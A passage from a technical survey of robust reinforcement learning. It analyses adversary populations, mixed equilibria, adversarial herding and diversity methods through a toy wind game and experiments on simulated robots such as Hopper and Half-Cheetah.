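| 2 | u = 0, w = 0 | 0 | Wind shrinks to a third each round |

At λ = 1.2, the players cycle only because their steps are too large. Small gradient steps by both players converge because the game is concave for the controller and convex for the adversary.

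A penalty on the adversary's actions can at best make the return convex in those actions. If the adversary is a neural network, its weights determine its actions, and the return may not be convex in the weights whatever the penalty. The clean threshold for the penalty applies to linear systems with quadratic costs and is more of an analogy for walking robots.

### Mixing over a long episode

When the adversary draws one policy and keeps it for an episode, the controller faces an unknown system that it can learn about. The adversary's mixed strategy then acts as a prior probability distribution over the systems the controller might face. The controller usually needs memory to respond well to this prior, because it learns about the system from past observations.

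An example from Grand-Clément also works with only two rounds. In each round, a robot chooses door 1 or door 2, collects a reward of 1 if it is behind that door, and returns to where it started. The adversary chooses which door has the reward before the first round and can't change it. Since the robot is back in the same state, a memoryless controller must choose door 1 with the same probability x both times. Its expected total is 2x if the reward is behind door 1 and 2(1 − x) if it is behind door 2, so it can guarantee at most 1.

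A controller with memory tosses a coin in the first round. If it finds the reward, it repeats its choice, and otherwise it switches. It averages ½ in the first round and always gets 1 in the second, for a guarantee of 1.5. A controller that always starts with door 1 and then learns gets only 1 in the worst case, so the coin toss still matters. The advantage of memory grows with more rounds. In Grand-Clément's original version, which continues forever with discounting, the guarantee at a discount factor of 0.9 is about 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it.

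The coin-tossing learner earns 1.5 whichever door gives the reward. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) connects this property to equilibrium. If the game between the controller and the prior has a value, some policy does equally well in all cases and is optimal for some prior. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops algorithms for this game, in which nature picks the prior that is worst for the learner. In its experiments, the resulting policies were much more robust than policies that adapt optimally under commonly used priors.

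By Kuhn's theorem, a single policy with memory can replace a mixture of policies. Suppose a fair coin decides at the start which of two wind policies is active. The wind blows north at each step with probability 0.9 under one policy and 0.1 under the other.

- At the first step, the wind blows north with probability ½.
- After a northerly first gust, the northern policy is active with probability 0.9, so the second gust is northerly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

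A single adversary that remembers its first gust and uses these probabilities produces the same distribution of winds as the population of two. In general, after each history, the single adversary averages the policies' next-action probabilities, weighting each policy by the probability that it is the active one.

A population of adversaries is thus partly a way to make up for missing memory. Memory can also replace a mixture of controllers. A network that tosses a coin at the fork and remembers the result implements the obstacle mixture by itself, so the best a single policy can achieve depends on what it can remember and how it can randomise. The theorem gives no reason to expect gradient training to find such behaviour.

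The controller may need only a small memory. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) identifies a class of robust decision problems in which a patient controller (one with a discount factor near 1) cannot get close to optimal with a policy based only on the current state and the time, but can with a policy that has a two-state memory.

### Which robust decision problems need randomness or memory

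Solving a robust Markov decision process means finding the controller with the best worst case over a set of transition probabilities. Whether a mixed equilibrium solves this problem depends on how freely the worst case can vary from one state or action to another. In the table, all sets are compact and returns are discounted.

| Uncertainty set | Policy that suffices |
|---|---|
| Worst case varies independently for each state and action | Deterministic, current state only |
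| Varies independently for each state; convex | Current state only, but may have to randomise |
| Varies independently for each state; not convex | May need memory |
| No independence between states | May need memory |

*Beyond discounted returns* (2023) credits the result in the first row to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). Grand-Clément credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with the proof that general sets may require memory. For the second row, *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) cites an example from the same 2013 work in which every optimal policy randomises. The 2018 paper also describes an exception to the last row, a class of sets that have links between states but need only deterministic policies.

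The first two rows differ in what the adversary sees. Independence for each state and action corresponds to an adversary that chooses the transition after seeing the action. Randomising doesn't help the controller there, for the same reason that the obstacle mixture fails against a gust that depends on the robot's side. Independence for each state alone corresponds to an adversary that sees the state but must choose before the action, so the controller can benefit from hiding its action. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of ½, playing either action with certainty guarantees 0. The optimal policy plays the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73, and guarantees about 0.85. The controller seldom has to mix many actions. If k numbers describe the uncertainty at a state, there is an optimal policy that randomises over at most k + 1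 actions there.

The two-door game belongs in the third row because its set contains only two possible worlds. The controller needs memory because the adversary must stick to one of them. If the adversary could choose anew in each round which door holds the reward, the controller would have nothing to learn, and its best guarantee over two rounds would drop from 1.5 to 1, which a memoryless coin toss achieves. In the last row, Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst case of a given policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method for it is unlikely to exist.

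Now suppose each adversary stands for one fixed set of transition probabilities. If the class of controllers includes all policies with memory, the controller's equilibrium mixture is also the robust controller against those adversaries. By Kuhn's theorem, the mixture is equivalent to a single policy with memory, and the value of the game is the best worst case that any policy can guarantee. This can fail if the controllers have no memory. In the two-door game, every mixture of memoryless controllers guarantees at most 1, but the robust controller guarantees 1.5.

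If the adversary can instead choose any randomised reaction to the state at every step, and both players have finitely many actions, the game falls in the second row. One memoryless controller that randomises afresh at every step can then achieve the full value of the game, without drawing a policy at the start of the episode. This weakens the theoretical case for mixing over whole policies in the games of Pinto and colleagues and of Tessler and colleagues. The remaining reasons to mix are practical limits, such as networks that can't express the randomness the equilibrium needs and training that doesn't find it. The case for mixing also depends on what the designer wants protection from. A controller that solves the game against every reacting adversary is also safe against a steady wind from an unknown direction, but it may earn less return than a controller with memory, which could work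 out the wind's direction.

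## Training against a randomly sampled population of adversaries

The simplest way to expose a controller to a mixture of adversaries is to train several at once and draw one at random for each episode. Vinitsky and colleagues call this method Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP). Because RAP produces a single controller, the population can only help training find the best fixed policy.

### The algorithm

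RAP uses the game in which the adversary adds its action to the controller's. In the experiments, the controller's motor commands lie between −1 and 1, and the adversary's lie between −0.25 and 0.25. The simulator clips the two separately. If the simulator clipped their sum, the controller could cancel some disturbances by always pushing at its limit.

Training starts with one neural network for the controller and one for each of the n adversaries, all with random weights. It then repeats two steps.

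1. Collect a batch of episodes. At the start of each episode, the program draws one adversary, each with probability 1/n, and that adversary plays until the episode ends.
2. Update every network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard gradient method that limits how far a policy moves in one update. The controller learns from all the episodes, and each adversary learns only from those it played in.

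The corresponding objective is

max over θ of min over ω₁, …, ωₙ of (1/n) Σᵢ h(θ, ωᵢ).

Training runs for 700 batches of 100,000 simulator steps, so the controller learns from 70 million steps. These steps are divided among the adversaries, so each adversary learns from about 23 million steps in a population of three and about 6 million in a population of eleven. A larger population takes no longer to train because the computer can process the adversaries' networks together.

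The adversaries get no reward for differing from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and noise in the gradient estimates to make them differ. They expect that if the controller overfits to one adversary, another will learn to exploit the resulting weakness. If there is only one way to make the controller fail, they expect all the adversaries to end up the same.

### Two adversaries in the wind game

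The wind game, with return −(u + w)² and winds between −1 and 1, shows when a population spreads out. Let there be two adversaries with winds w₁ and w₂, and let m be the average of the two. The controller meets each of them half the time, while each adversary follows the gradient of its own return. With small steps at equal rates,

- u changes at the rate −2(u + m),
- w₁ changes at the rate +2(u + w₁), and
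- w₂ changes at the rate +2(u + w₂).

Subtracting the last line from the one before it, the gap g = w₁ − w₂ changes at the rate 2g, so

g(t) = g(0)e^(2t)

until one of the winds reaches a bound. The push u has dropped out, so the controller can't slow the separation. Once the winds are at 1 and −1, the controller's push moves to 0, which is the equilibrium push. This resting point is stable. If noise moves u a little to one side, the controller returns to 0, and as long as u stays between −1 and 1 both winds keep pressing against their bounds.

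However, the adversaries don't always separate in time. If they start with exactly the same wind, the gap between them stays at zero and the pair behaves like a single adversary. If they start very close together, both may drift to the same bound before the gap grows. The table shows three runs that start from a push of 0.5.

| Starting winds | Final winds | Final push | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
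| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 0.001 and −0.001 | 1 and 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 1 and −1 | 0 | −1 |

In the second run, the average wind drifts to the bound in about one unit of time, during which the gap grows only by a factor of e², or about 7. With this starting push and winds that start symmetrically around 0, the pair splits only if the initial gap is at least about 0.085. If the push starts at 0, any gap is enough, because the average wind doesn't drift.

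The split also depends on the shape of the return. With the penalty λ²w² on strong winds from the previous section, the gap changes at the rate 2(1 − λ²)g. It grows when λ < 1, where the adversary has to randomise in equilibrium. When λ > 1, a pure equilibrium exists, so the adversary needs only one policy. The gap then shrinks and the population collapses to a single policy, as Vinitsky and colleagues expect.

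Larger populations raise another problem because the draw is uniform and three adversaries, for example, can't split evenly between two bounds. If two settle at 1 and one at −1, the controller settles at u = −1/3, and the wind at −1 then lowers the return to about −1.78. With five adversaries, a three-to-two split leaves a worst case of −1.44 and a four-to-one split leaves −2.56. All of these are better than the −4 of a single adversary but worse than the −1 that the controller could guarantee. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, groups RAP with methods that prioritise some members of the population or compute the probabilities by solving a game.

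### Exact minimisation would remove the benefit

In the population objective, each adversary appears only in its own term of the average. The minimum of the average is therefore the average of the separate minimums, and these are all equal:

min over ω₁, …, ωₙ of (1/n) Σᵢ h(θ, ωᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ωᵢ of h(θ, ωᵢ) = min over ω of h(θ, ω).

The right-hand side is the single-adversary problem, so if every adversary minimised exactly against each candidate controller, adding more of them would change nothing. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves the same equality for an objective that takes the worst of the learned adversaries instead of their average. It concludes that extra adversaries help the optimisation process but do not change the solution being sought.

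Any gain must then come from adversaries that minimise imperfectly, or from both sides learning at the same time. Both occur in the wind game. When the three adversaries are at 1, 1 and −1 and the controller is at u = −1/3, the strongest wind against the controller's push is −1, so the two adversaries at 1 are not playing best responses. They stay there because a small step away from 1 makes them weaker. If all three could jump to their best response, they would all choose −1, the controller would move to u = 1, and the population would follow the same cycle as a single adversary.

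Simultaneous learning matters because the controller also adapts to the population. If the adversaries had to commit first, the controller's best push would be minus the average wind, and its expected return would be minus the variance of the winds. A single adversary has no variance, so the controller gets 0. Two adversaries at opposite bounds hold it to −1, three to −8/9 and five to −24/25. In this order of play, a population is stronger than a single adversary because it can act as a mixed strategy. Simultaneous training does not exactly solve either this problem or the one in which the controller commits first.

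Vinitsky and colleagues say that they "do not have a compelling theoretical understanding of why multiple adversaries are helping". They suggest that the population may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or that having more adversaries makes it more likely that at least one is strong. They also ask whether the benefit would disappear if a single adversary had its own source of randomness. It would in the wind game, where one adversary could toss a coin b = ±1 at the start of the episode and blow w = c + kb, with c and k learned. The controller's expected return is then −(u + c)² − k², so the adversary's gradient descent makes k grow at the rate 2k. The two possible winds, c + k and c − k, move apart exactly as two separate adversaries do. Experiments would be needed to show whether the same substitution works for a walking robot, and theirs did not include such an adversary.

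### Results on three simulated robots

Vinitsky and colleagues trained controllers for the Hopper, Half-Cheetah and four-legged Ant robots against populations of one, three and five adversaries. They compared these controllers with others trained using either domain randomisation or ordinary PPO with no adversary.

A controller's score against its own adversary is hard to use for choosing training settings, because it depends on the adversary's strength as well as the controller's. The experimenters therefore chose settings by performance on a validation set of simulators with altered mass and friction, and then trained each method with ten random seeds. For the Hopper, the validation set multiplied the torso's mass and the friction of all parts by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. For the other two robots, the mass factor ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction factor from 0.1 to 0.9. A holdout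 set of eight further tests per robot gave some body parts the highest friction in the range and the rest the lowest.

Domain randomisation trained directly on the validation ranges, which gave it an advantage there. The adversaries could not reproduce most of the changes in either set. The table gives the average total reward per episode.

| Robot and test set | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomisation |
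|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, holdout | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-Cheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| Half-Cheetah, holdout | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, holdout | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

The effect is by far the largest on the Hopper. On the holdout set, a policy trained against three adversaries scores 75% higher than one trained against a single adversary. It comes close to domain randomisation, although its training used no information about which physical quantities would change. On the Hopper's validation set, training against a single adversary does slightly worse than training against none, in contrast to the gains Pinto and colleagues reported.

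The Hopper's average hides a sharp division between the tests, which the results for individual tests reveal.

| Hopper holdout tests | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five tests (A, B, D, F, G) | 420 | 1170 | 2190 | 2150 | 1610 |
| Average of three tests (C, E, H) | 560 | 500 | 600 | 590 | 1680 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from five of the eight tests, where the populations also beat domain randomisation by a wide margin. On the other three, they barely improve on a controller trained without an adversary. Domain randomisation scores between 1560 and 1710 on every test, so someone who cares about the worst test would clearly prefer it, even though the two methods' overall averages are close, at 1598 and 1636. It isn't clear why the populations do so much better on some tests than on others. For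 example, tests A and H both lower the friction of the floor and the foot, and differ only in the friction of the torso and thigh, which a hopping robot seldom puts on the ground, but the controller trained with three adversaries averages 2210 on one and 600 on the other.

On Half-Cheetah, training against five adversaries instead of one raises the holdout average by 13% and gives a higher mean on every test. The results also vary more, with standard deviations on the individual tests of 790 to 1250, compared with 260 to 730 for one adversary. This spread is more of a concern in robust control than in ordinary reinforcement learning, since an engineer might deploy the controller from an unlucky run.

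On Ant, training against three adversaries improves the holdout average by only 2% over training against one, and training against five does no better than one. The improvement comes from the four easier tests, where policies from every method walk well. On these, policies trained against three adversaries score about 200 points more than those trained against one, with standard deviations about half as large. But they do worse on three of the four hard tests, where scores range from about 100 to 1400. Domain randomisation has the highest mean on all eight tests.

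### Domain randomisation on Half-Cheetah

Domain randomisation does much worse than plain PPO on Half-Cheetah, even on the mass and friction ranges it trained on. Its controller does well at low friction and poorly elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues first attribute this to the averaged objective, which lets a policy neglect some simulators.

That explanation must be incomplete. The validation score is an average over the training ranges, so a policy that maximised the training average should score at least as well as any other policy of the same type. Yet the policy trained with domain randomisation scores about 1800 points lower than a controller trained without it. The optimiser must have failed to find a good policy, and Vinitsky and colleagues also partly attribute the result to optimisation difficulties. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation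 became the most robust method they tested on this robot.

RAP does not need a friction range for training, so it avoids this mistake. It does need a limit on the adversary's strength, and the experimenters used the validation simulators to choose RAP's training settings. Those settings therefore still reflected some knowledge of the likely changes.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

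Scores under altered friction don't directly show whether a controller has overfitted to its adversary. To test this, Vinitsky and colleagues played each controller against the adversaries from its own training run and from runs with other random seeds. The results form a square matrix, with each controller's score against the adversaries it trained with on the diagonal. Each entry averages 20 trials.

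Controllers trained with one adversary per run score high against that adversary at the end of training but very low against others. With three adversaries per run, controllers keep most of their performance when the adversaries change.

The two stopping points of the single-adversary wind game would produce the same pattern, with 0 on the diagonal and −4 off it, where each controller is paired with the adversary from the other stopping point.

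The experiment is good evidence that a controller trained against a single adversary overfits to it, because the adversaries from other runs belong to the class that the controller should withstand. It is weaker evidence that training against three adversaries produces a robust controller. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries in the three-adversary runs might be weak. They respond that the controllers from those runs also score better under altered mass and friction, but on Ant there is hardly any improvement.

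Each entry for three adversaries is also an average over the three, so good results against two can mask a poor result against the third. In the wind game, a controller at u = −1/3 averages −1.33 against winds of −1, −1 and 1 from another run, but scores −1.78 against the worst of these winds.

A swapped adversary has also never trained against the controller it is tested against. Czempin and Gleave (2022) make this distinction in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* and instead train new opponents against the finished policy. Dong and colleagues did the same for RAP and found that it had a clear advantage over training with a single adversary on only one of three robots, the Hopper.

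### How many adversaries to use

A larger population can represent more kinds of disturbance, but Vinitsky and colleagues expected diminishing returns because the adversaries share a fixed number of simulator steps. They trained Hopper controllers with populations of up to eleven adversaries, the most that fit in their machines' memory, and ran ten seeds for each size. The holdout score rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined.

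They suggest that adversaries in a large population train on too little data and that the controller learns to exploit the adversaries' mistakes, but they say they have not shown this to be the cause. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) describes the same difficulty for population methods in general, where a finite budget means that each best response has to stop training early and the population fills with under-trained policies.

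Czempin and Gleave removed this shortage by giving every opponent as many training steps as the main policy, so training with n opponents takes n + 1 times the main policy's steps in total. They tested this in two games, each between two players of similar power. In Laser Tag, players move on a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Policies trained against larger populations were generally harder to exploit, up to the largest population of 80. A new opponent needed almost twice as many training steps to beat a policy trained with 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play, in which a policy trains against itself. In Simple Push, a continuous game in which one player tries to keep the other away from a hidden target, training against two opponents helped, but larger populations, up to 16, did no better.

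Czempin and Gleave attribute the difference to the number of distinct strategies in each game, and suggest that adversaries that can only disturb a robot's dynamics have few. That could explain why RAP's benefit levels off after three adversaries, but not why the score falls, because surplus adversaries with a full training budget should only duplicate the others. Too little data per adversary is a more plausible reason for the decline. Giving each of RAP's adversaries a full budget could test this.

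Training against a uniform draw from a population can also do worse than training against one opponent. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated two-turbine wind farm while an adversary falsified the sensor readings. In one scheme, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In another, it trained against a uniform draw from all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise. They then tested the best controller from each scheme against the strongest adversaries from all the schemes. In its worst case, the controller from the latest-adversary scheme still produced about 8% more power than a simple baseline, while the other two controllers had worst-case losses of 32% and 39%. However, the uniform draw gave the best results in nearly every round of training when the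 sensors were accurate or had only ordinary noise.

Each of the wind farm's stored adversaries stopped learning once the next controller began to train, so it could not respond if a later controller found a way to exploit it. RAP's adversaries keep learning throughout, which the separation of the winds in the wind game depends on. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary greatly between random seeds and would almost certainly differ with other seeds.

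## Weighting the worst adversaries and keeping the population varied

When a controller trains against adversaries drawn uniformly from a population of ten, nine similar ones take up 90% of its training, even if the other one does the most damage. Dong and colleagues concentrate training on the adversaries that currently lower the return most, a method they call adversarial herding. Other researchers make the adversaries differ from one another so that the population contains more than one kind of threat.

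### Adversarial herding

The method keeps m adversaries and repeats three steps.

1. Play the controller against every adversary and estimate the return against each.
2. Update only the k adversaries with the lowest returns. The other m − k stay as they are.
3. Estimate the returns again, select the worst k again, and update the controller on episodes against those k.

In the experiments, m is 10 and k is 3, and the adversaries push on the robot's body as in Pinto and colleagues' game. Setting k = m gives the controller the same objective as a uniform draw, while setting k = 1 trains it against only the strongest adversary.

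Suppose that in the wind game, with return −(u + w)², ten adversaries have settled at the two bounds, some at w = 1 and the rest at w = −1. If the split is uneven, a controller trained on a uniform draw from the ten does worse against the rarer wind. Training on the worst three adversaries instead corrects most of this.

| Adversaries at 1 and at −1 | Worst-case return, uniform draw | Worst-case return, worst three |
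|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 and 2 | −2.56 | −1 |
| 9 and 1 | −3.24 | −1.78 |
| 10 and 0 | −4 | −4 |

In the last row there is nothing for the selection to work with, because no adversary blows the other way.

Step 2 makes that last row less likely. When two adversaries start at 0.001 and −0.001, with the push at 0.5, and both learn at every step, they drift to the same bound, as in the previous section. If only the worse one learns, the first adversary moves to 1 while the second stays near 0. Because the second hasn't followed the first, it becomes the worse of the two once the push falls past −0.5, and its gradient then points towards −1. The pair ends up at opposite bounds and the controller hovers around 0, where its worst case is −1.

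### The link to conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, an established measure in the study of risk, is the average of a random return over its worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. With k = 3 and m = 10, herding trains the controller on the conditional value at risk, at a fraction of 0.3, of its return against an adversary drawn uniformly from the population.

This quantity also has a form that looks like a game. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the expected return after an opponent has reweighted the outcomes as harmfully as a limited budget allows. For a herd, the formula is

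average over the worst k = min over q of Σᵢ qᵢ h(θ, ωᵢ), with each qᵢ between 0 and 1/k and Σᵢ qᵢ = 1.

The opponent does best by putting the maximum allowed weight, 1/k, on each of the k worst adversaries. When k = 1, this cap has no effect, so the opponent may use any mixed strategy over the population. When k = m, it must weight all m adversaries equally.

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) had already applied this objective to simulators instead of learned adversaries. At each iteration they drew 240 simulators from a fixed distribution over masses, friction, joint damping and inertia, and ran one episode in each. They updated the controller on all the episodes for the first 100 iterations and only on the worst ones for the next 100. Using only the worst tenth from the start made learning unstable, because the controller saw too few good episodes.

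On the Hopper, training on the worst tenth of episodes instead of all of them lowered the average return only slightly, from 3224 to 3063, and raised the tenth-percentile return from 1354 to 2848. The fifth percentile rose less, from 1198 to 1618, so bad outcomes became rarer but still occurred.

### Exact minimisation removes the relief from pessimism

Dong and colleagues give two reasons for using a herd of adversaries. The first is that a single adversary that follows its gradient may stop at a weak local optimum, and several are less likely to all do so. The second is that worst-case training can make a controller too cautious. If a helicopter's adversary can set physically impossible conditions, the controller gives up performance in real conditions to do slightly better in impossible ones. Averaging over the worst three adversaries is supposed to reduce the influence of such extreme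 cases.

It does so if the adversaries are fixed. Suppose one of the ten lowers the return to −100 and the others lower it to −10. The average over the worst three is then −40, so the extreme case counts for much less than it would under a pure worst-case objective.

But the adversaries in a herd learn, and exact minimisation leads back to the single-adversary problem, as it does for a uniform population. The average over the worst k is lowest when all m adversaries adopt the most damaging policy, so

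min over ω₁, …, ωₘ of (average over the worst k) = min over ω of h(θ, ω)

for every k from 1 to m. In the example, the other nine adversaries learn to copy the extreme one, and the average falls to −100.

Dong and colleagues prove this equality only for k = 1, but it also holds for the worst-k average, which they introduce to make the controller less pessimistic. The average can therefore reduce pessimism only while the adversaries haven't finished minimising. EPOpt avoids this problem because its distribution over simulators is fixed, so they cannot all move to the worst setting. Wu and colleagues penalise the adversary in dangerous states, which also has an effect under exact minimisation because it changes the adversary's reward. When they made the adversary stronger in those states instead, training became badly unstable.

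### How many adversaries a herd needs

A small set of adversaries can approximate a large class if it contains a close substitute for each adversary in the class. Two adversaries are within ε of each other if no controller's returns against them differ by more than ε. A set of adversaries is an ε-cover if every adversary in the class is within ε of some member of the set. Any controller's worst return against an ε-cover is within ε of its worst return against the whole class.

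Dong and colleagues get a cover by using a maximal packing, which is a set of adversaries that are all more than ε apart and to which no other adversary can be added without breaking that rule. They prove that such a set is a cover and state that it has at least r/ε members, where r bounds the difference between any two adversaries. From this they conclude that about 1/ε adversaries are enough.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a lower bound on the size of a packing doesn't imply that a small one exists. The lower bound itself needs a further assumption, since if the class contains only two adversaries, no packing has more than two members, however small ε is.

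An upper bound depends on how many parameters the adversaries have. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the size of a cover grows up to (C/ε)ᵖ, for some constant C, when the functions have p parameters and vary at a limited rate with them. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) gives an example with a single parameter, where the size does grow like 1/ε. If one parameter takes 10 adversaries, six parameters take about a million at the same accuracy. The networks in the herding experiments have three layers of 256 units, and so more than 130,000 weights.

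A second theorem in the herding paper applies to adversaries drawn at random. It assumes that the chance of a random adversary being within a distance ε of the worst one is at least proportional to ε, which again suits a single parameter. If that chance is 0.1, 29 random adversaries are enough to include a close one with 95% probability. If five independent parameters each have to fall in the right tenth of their range, about 300,000 are needed. The guarantee also covers only a fixed controller, while training keeps changing the controller.

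These counts are probably far too high for most robots, because a cover has to approximate every adversary and the controller only needs those that could be the worst. In the wind game, two fixed winds at 1 and −1 give the exact worst case for every push. Ten adversaries may therefore be plenty for the Hopper, but the theorems don't prove this. The theorems are also about fixed adversaries, and Dong and colleagues switch to adversaries that learn because they can't check in practice whether a set is a packing.

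### Results against newly trained adversaries

Dong and colleagues compared herding with a uniform population of ten, a single adversary and no adversary. After training, they froze each controller and trained new adversaries against it, repeating this with ten random seeds. The table gives the normalised return, with its spread, against the worst adversary.

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Uniform population | Herd |
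|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.007 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.16 ± 0.1 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 ± 0.26 | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |

The herd has the highest average on all three robots and scores about twice as high as the uniform population on two of them. If the spreads are standard deviations over ten independent runs, its lead over the uniform population is a little over three standard errors on Hopper and Walker2d and about two on Half-Cheetah.

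Some of this lead has little to do with resisting adversaries. On Walker2d with no disturbance, the uniform population's controller scored 0.43 and the herd's scored 0.84, so the uniform population's controller had not learned to walk well. The worst adversary lowered each controller's score by about a fifth from its undisturbed level. On the Hopper, the losses were 17% for the uniform population and 12% for the herd. The herd's controller clearly held up better only on Half-Cheetah, where it lost 40% and the uniform population's lost 68%. The size of the population may also have put the uniform draw at a disadvantage, since Vinitsky and colleagues got their best Hopper results with three adversaries.

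These controllers learned with trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO. When Dong and colleagues repeated the tests with PPO, the herd still led on Half-Cheetah (0.51, against 0.28 for the uniform population) and Walker2d (0.71 against 0.53), but the spreads were wider. On the Hopper, a single adversary did as well as the herd (0.88 against 0.87), and its results varied much less. The benefit of a herd on that robot therefore depends on the learning algorithm.

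An ablation on the Hopper supports the rule of updating only the worst adversaries. When all ten adversaries learned at every iteration, the return against a new worst adversary fell from 0.84 ± 0.14 to 0.63 ± 0.22, and the undisturbed return fell from 0.95 to 0.86. One reason may be that the adversaries become alike, as the two in the wind game do when they drift to the same bound. That can't be the whole explanation, because the wind-game controller does perfectly against the adversaries it trained with, while the Hopper's controller did badly even against the worst adversary it trained with. The Hopper result looks more like a failure to learn than like overfitting.

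All the herding runs used k = 3, so they can't show whether averaging over three adversaries makes a controller less pessimistic than training on the single worst one.

### Pushing the adversaries apart

If the adversaries must differ from one another, they can't all copy the most damaging policy, so the worst-k average is milder than the worst case even after exact minimisation. Neither herding nor the uniform method of Vinitsky and colleagues requires the adversaries to differ.

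Random starting weights alone may not produce much variety. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports populations of 16 policies that learned to control three simulated robots from camera images. It measures diversity with the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different behaviours. Policies trained independently scored between 1.2 and 1.5, so all 16 behaved almost the same way. Adding a repulsion term between them raised the score to between 1.9 and 4.2. It also raised average performance on two robots but lowered it on the humanoid. Adversaries may spread out more readily than these ordinary controllers, which all solved the same task, because each adversary can exploit a different weakness.

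Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, built repulsion into a population that chooses simulator settings. Each member, which they call a particle, is a small policy that proposes settings such as friction or engine strength. With φᵢ for the weights of particle i, J for its expected reward and N for the number of particles, the update is

φᵢ ← φᵢ + (η/N) Σⱼ [ k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ∇J(φⱼ) + τ ∇k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ],

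where both gradients are with respect to φⱼ. The kernel k is close to 1 for particles with similar weights and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term moves each particle towards higher reward and shares gradients between neighbours. The second moves it away from its neighbours, with a strength set by the temperature τ.

With the Gaussian kernel that Mehta and colleagues use, the repulsion is zero between identical particles, strongest at a moderate distance, and weak again far away. The repulsion acts on the networks' weights, and two networks with very different weights can behave identically. It therefore encourages different behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

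A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish episodes in altered simulators from episodes in the default one. Particles receive more reward for settings that make the controller's behaviour easier to recognise as altered, so the game is not zero-sum. As the controller learns to cope with a setting, its behaviour there becomes closer to its behaviour in the default simulator, and the particles shift to other settings. In a lunar landing task, the particles sampled engine strengths almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, and shifted to weak ones once the controller had mastered the strong ones.

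The resulting controller landed well with weak engines, but one trained on uniformly drawn engine strengths did not. In a task where an arm pushes a puck, the method beat uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions outside the training range. On two real robot tasks, with 125 trials per method and setting, it did as well or better and its results varied less.

Uniform sampling is already as varied as the ranges allow, so these gains must come from concentrating on useful settings. The repulsion limits that concentration, and the comparison with uniform sampling doesn't show how much the repulsion contributes. The repulsion also doesn't protect against impossible settings. When the range of engine strengths included values too weak for any safe landing, the particles concentrated on those values, and the controller learned badly until the researchers narrowed the range.

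Mehlman and Falco (2024), in *Satellite Chasers*, tested a diversity term more directly, although their adversaries are pursuing spacecraft and not disturbances. A simulated satellite has to reach a goal and return while two others try to block or ram it. The pursuers' training includes the penalty

(c − D)²,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two pursuer policies' action distributions differ in the same situation, and c is a target value. The penalty fades out before the evading satellite starts to train against the pursuers, which then stop learning. In tests against hand-written pursuers, the evader succeeded in 26% of episodes after training with one pursuer policy, 36.5% with two, and 48.5% with two and the full diversity method.

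Much of that last gain depends on the periodic output function that Mehlman and Falco added to the pursuers' networks to keep the penalty from destabilising training. With the penalty but an ordinary output layer, the success rate was 40%, only 3.5 points above the rate for two pursuers without any diversity term. They report these averages without spreads, so that difference could be noise.

The penalty also discourages policies from differing by more than the target. For two Gaussian policies of equal width, D is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. The target in these experiments, c = 1, is a distance of about 1.4 standard deviations. Two opposite winds at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, are 20 standard deviations apart, so D is 200 and the penalty would make them more alike. Mehlman and Falco note that c needs retuning whenever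 the number of pursuer policies changes. Karthikeyan and Pant describe sensitivity to how the adversaries are tuned as a general weakness of methods that shape a population's diversity.

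## Adding best responses one at a time: double oracle and policy-space response oracles

When adversaries are drawn uniformly from a population, the probability of each disturbance depends on how many copies of it the population happens to contain. Methods that make adversaries differ from one another require tuning a target or strength for that difference. Double oracle instead uses the game to determine both the population's members and their probabilities. It adds one best response at a time for each player, keeps every policy it has found, and computes how often to play each one.

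### A robot that avoids cameras

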